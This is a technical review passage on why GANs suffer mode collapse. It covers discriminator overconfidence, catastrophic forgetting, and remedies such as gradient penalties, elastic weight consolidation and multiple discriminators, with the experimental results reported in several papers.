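Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018), in *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, trained an ordinary GAN on eight clusters of points in a ring and mapped D's scores across the plane. The scores rose with distance from the generated points, whether or not there was real data in that direction. Large areas had scores very close to 0 or 1, and some real points had scores near 0. Mangalam and Garg (2021), in *Overcoming Mode Collapse with Adaptive Multi Adversarial Training*, found a similar pattern with two clusters. Once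 G had collapsed onto one cluster, D gave high scores to the region without generated points, regardless of how much real data it contained.

Thanh-Tung and Tran explain this with a version of the Dirac-GAN in which the only real point is 0 and the generated samples are all at one other point. They prove that if D has one hidden layer and bounded weights, the score from the D that best separates the two points either only rises or only falls along the line. Suppose the generated point is at 1 and D has two hidden units, both leaky ReLUs with a slope of 0.2 for negative inputs. The best D then gives the generated point a raw score of −2 and the real point a score of 0, but it gives a score of 4 to the point −10, where there has never been a real or generated sample.

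They found a similar pattern on MNIST with fully connected networks. They picked a random direction in the space of images and recorded D's scores along a line in that direction through each real digit. The score fell steadily along every line after 100,000 updates, but rose steadily along the same lines after 200,000. In both cases, noisy images on one side of a digit scored higher than the digit itself.

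The lines extended 100 units in each direction, which changes a typical pixel by about 3.6. This puts pixel values far outside the valid range, so G probably couldn't produce the most distant images. The effect also depends on the network. A convolutional discriminator trained on faces gave many real photographs higher scores than their noisy neighbours, and its scores had no large flat regions near 0 or 1. But on CIFAR-10, the same design failed to separate real images from noisy ones.

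### Whether the generator follows the high scores

On the ring of clusters, D's slope pointed in nearly the same direction at every generated point. Almost all the points moved together and circled the ring indefinitely. If D had been fixed, following its slope would have carried them past the real data and away from it.

G's updates depend on the slope of D's score at G's samples, whereas overconfidence concerns the size of the score. Doubling every logit would make D more confident without changing which input scores highest or the direction of the slope at any sample. Samples move toward a distant region with a score of 0.999 only if the score rises along the way.

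Thanh-Tung and Tran trained a GAN on MNIST with the R1 penalty, which flattens D at real data. D still gave some distant noise higher scores than real digits, because R1 doesn't apply far from the data. Yet G's samples were much better and more varied than those of the ordinary GAN. Each real digit was at a local peak of D's score, so nearby samples moved towards the data. Spuriously high scores are evidently harmless if D's gradient doesn't lead G's samples to them.

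### Forgetting in the discriminator

The cycle also requires D's scores to become wrong in regions that G has left. Neural networks tend to abruptly lose what they learned from an earlier task when they train on a new one, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Each update of G changes D's task slightly, and D no longer trains on G's old samples.

On the ring, by iteration 3,500, D classified the points generated at iteration 3,000 as real. Liang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Network Training is a Continual Learning Problem*, measured this forgetting on digits. They saved 70,000 generated digits at regular intervals while training a DCGAN, then trained a single new discriminator on each set in turn. After each new set, its ability to recognise the previous one dropped steeply. This test exaggerates the problem because the discriminator trained to convergence on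 each set, which doesn't happen in a normal GAN.

However, a high score for old samples isn't necessarily a mistake. The ideal discriminator depends on the current generator, not earlier versions of it. If G leaves mode A for mode B, the ideal score for A rises from 1/3 to 1. If the old samples lay where there are no real data, the ideal score there becomes undefined once G has left. D's loss therefore doesn't penalize forgetting, even though forgetting can lead G back to regions it has left.

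Adding old samples to D's training data changes the ideal scores. If half of the generated samples D receives are old ones from A and half are current ones from B, the ideal score is 1/2 for both modes. This stops the jumping, but it also removes the signal that A is missing. If 70% of the samples are current, the ideal scores are 0.63 for A and 0.42 for B, which still push G towards A, but much more weakly than before. The old samples therefore slow G's reaction, which can help even if D was never overconfident.

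#### Experiments with memory

In the modified Dirac-GAN, replaying a single old sample was enough to bring G close to the real point, with only small fluctuations. But Thanh-Tung and Tran note that the number of stored samples needed to represent a distribution grows exponentially with its dimension.

Liang and colleagues preserved D's weights instead of old samples. They used elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty to D's loss:

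$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i S_i\,(\theta_i-\bar\theta_i)^2$$

Here $\theta_i$ is one of D's weights, $\bar\theta_i$ is an average of its past values, and $S_i$ measures how much it mattered for recognising earlier samples. The oldest values count least. The table shows Inception scores on the ring of eight clusters, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Inception score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
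| Real data | 7.87 | – |
| Ordinary GAN | 2.84 | 2.33 |
| Spectral normalisation | 6.76 | 2.02 |
| Historical averaging | 7.31 | 0.16 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 7.67 | 0.11 |

Historical averaging is the special case in which every weight is equally important, and it already gives most of the improvement. Much of the benefit may therefore come from slowing the discriminator's changes in general, and Liang and colleagues accept that their method can be seen as a way of doing this. On CIFAR-10, their method improved the FID of a DCGAN from 41.4 to 34.8, but improved WGAN-GP's only from 30.2 to 29.7.

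Two related papers give D an extra task that does not change when G does. *Self-Supervised GAN to Counter Forgetting* (2018) uses a toy example in which a classifier's accuracy drops to chance when its data change. Training it to recognise how far an image has been rotated prevents the drop. *Self-Supervised GANs via Auxiliary Rotation Loss* (2018) trains D on the same task with real images only, so that its features depend less on the current G.

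Thanh-Tung and Tran proposed multiplying the discriminator's loss on real data by ten. This raised a DCGAN's Inception score on CIFAR-10 from 2.05 to 3.38. Mangalam and Garg report that the method did worse than a plain DCGAN in their tests. Their plain DCGAN scored about 6, so the method had probably only partly fixed a GAN that was barely working in the earlier experiment.

Mangalam and Garg add discriminators during training. They keep a few real examples and add a discriminator when an existing one scores any of these examples much higher than the average of all the discriminators, which they take as a sign that G has dropped that example's mode. On Stacked MNIST, a DCGAN trained this way covered all 1,000 modes. On CIFAR-10, one GAN had an FID of 16.4 with three discriminators and 36.4 with a single discriminator that had about as many weights as the three combined, so size alone doesn't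 explain the gain.

Their method doesn't isolate the effect of forgetting, though. G's loss gives the most weight to the discriminator that scores G's samples lowest, so a spuriously high score from one discriminator counts for less when another gives a lower one. The improvement could come from less forgetting, from fewer spurious scores, or from both. Every method they tested, including their own, lost more than a quarter of the modes on the most complex of their artificial datasets.

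### Steep slopes around real data

Another explanation for mode collapse is that D's score changes steeply near the data. Kodali, Abernethy and colleagues (2017), in *On Convergence and Stability of GANs*, suggested that a collapsed GAN has settled into a bad local equilibrium, where neither network can improve through a small change to its weights. They treated cycling as a separate problem. In the collapses they examined, D's score often changed very steeply around some real examples, which would lead the generator to map many latent codes to the same output.

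Their remedy, DRAGAN, adds a penalty at noisy copies of real examples:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\delta}\Big[\big(\lVert\nabla D(x+\delta)\rVert-k\big)^2\Big]$$

where x is a real example, δ is random noise and k is the target slope, usually 1. They compared it with other methods on CIFAR-10, using 100 randomly chosen pairs of networks. The average final Inception score was 2.91 for the ordinary GAN, 3.49 for WGAN-GP and 3.70 for DRAGAN. With the standard DCGAN design, however, DRAGAN did slightly worse than the ordinary GAN, at 6.90 against 6.99. The penalty seems to help mainly when the networks are hard to train.

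The steep slopes may be a result of collapse as well as a cause. If G concentrates its samples near one real example, D has to change its score sharply there to tell the samples from the example. Reducing the slopes improves training, which is better evidence of causation than the fact that steep slopes and collapse occur together. But Mescheder and colleagues found that DRAGAN, like WGAN-GP, fails to converge in the Dirac-GAN.

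Fedus, Rosca and colleagues (2017), in *Many Paths to Equilibrium*, tested the DRAGAN and WGAN-GP penalties with the standard non-saturating loss on coloured digits, faces and CIFAR-10, using 27 combinations of settings for each model. Without a penalty, some runs collapsed severely. Both penalties reduced collapse and made training less sensitive to the settings, but with each penalty, G still collapsed on one dataset. Neither penalty was clearly better, and combining them did not improve results further. Fedus and colleagues left open how the penalties work.

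Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, offered an explanation based on overfitting. Suppose D always scores real examples at least 0.6 and generated ones at most 0.4. If a generated sample comes within 0.01 of a real example, D's score must rise by at least 0.2 over that distance, so its average slope is at least 20. This minimum slope grows without limit as the two points get closer.

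One such sample can dominate G's update. In a batch of 64, a sample with a slope of 100 outweighs the other 63 even if they all have a slope of 1 in the opposite direction. G's shared weights then move many samples towards the same real example. Collapse can happen this way without overconfidence in the usual sense, because none of the discriminator's scores has to be extreme.

Thanh-Tung and colleagues therefore penalised any slope in D at random points on the lines between real and generated samples. A penalty only at the samples would allow D to be flat there and very steep in between. In a test with two overlapping bell curves, D's score surface was closer to the ideal discriminator's with their penalty than with the others. On a ring of eight widely spaced clusters, their GAN learned the distribution, while GANs with the other penalties collapsed to some extent.

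The penalty has to be strong enough. When Thanh-Tung and Tran used a weak version on MNIST, G collapsed mildly even though D showed no forgetting. D had a narrow peak at each real digit and scores close to 0 around it, so most generated samples received almost no gradient. D's extreme errors did reduce variety here, but they came from rejecting realistic inputs too confidently, which is the opposite of the error that starts the proposed cycle.

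### The case for a strong discriminator

Goodfellow advises against weakening D to reduce any harm its overconfidence does to G, because only an optimal discriminator estimates the density ratio correctly. He prefers to change G's loss or smooth the targets for real samples.

Experiments only partly support this position. In one of Fedus and colleagues' tests, updating D 100 times for each update of G gave worse results than updating it one, five or ten times, and a gradient penalty reduced the damage. With five D updates per G update on MNIST, Thanh-Tung and colleagues found that GANs without their penalty learned nothing in 10,000 iterations, while GANs with it produced recognisable digits after 1,000.

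Thanh-Tung and colleagues point out that more training brings D closer to perfectly separating its training examples, which is different from being the ideal discriminator. Goodfellow's argument supports a discriminator that is accurate on the full distributions, which an overconfident one is not. His argument is therefore compatible with the view that overconfidence causes collapse, but not with weakening D in response.

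### A smoother discriminator that still missed modes

The Stacked MNIST experiment by Huang and colleagues is the clearest available test. They penalized D's slope at both real and generated images. With the classic loss, training was stable but G still missed 307 of the 1,000 modes. Switching to the relativistic loss recovered all 307. If steep slopes at the samples were the only cause of mode dropping, the penalties should have prevented it with either loss.

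This doesn't rule out overconfidence, because the penalties don't guarantee moderate scores. Even a gentle slope can produce an extreme score far enough from the data. D could also be steep between the samples, where these penalties don't apply. Huang and colleagues found that D's average squared slope was about the same on real and generated images from early in training, which suggests less overfitting. But they did not measure D's calibration or its scores on out-of-distribution inputs. Their comparison also doesn't show how many modes the penalties preserved, since training diverged without the penalty on generated images.

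The success of the relativistic loss is harder to reconcile with the idea that D's scores must be calibrated. This loss depends only on differences between scores, so D can guide G to all 1,000 modes even if its individual scores are meaningless as probabilities. The differences may still have been accurate, however.

### How collapse affects the discriminator

Mode collapse can also make D less reliable, because a collapsed generator gives D only a few kinds of fake to reject. If all the generated points are in one cluster of the ring, D can lower its loss with any boundary that cuts off that cluster, and it doesn't need to learn much about the other seven. Thanh-Tung and Tran conclude that collapse and forgetting make each other worse.

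Mangalam and Garg's measurements on Stacked MNIST fit this description. At each stage of training, they tested how well a small classifier could recognise the modes of real images from D's internal features. In an ordinary DCGAN, the classifier's accuracy fell almost to its level with a randomly weighted discriminator, and G then collapsed completely. With the added discriminators, the accuracy and the number of modes stayed high.

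D's decline appears to have come first, but G's coverage was already low and falling, so partial collapse may have caused the decline. The measurement also shows how well D's features distinguish real images, not how confident D is on unfamiliar ones. A more direct test would be to train two identical discriminators, one against a fixed collapsed generator and the other against a fixed varied one, then compare their scores on the same out-of-distribution inputs.
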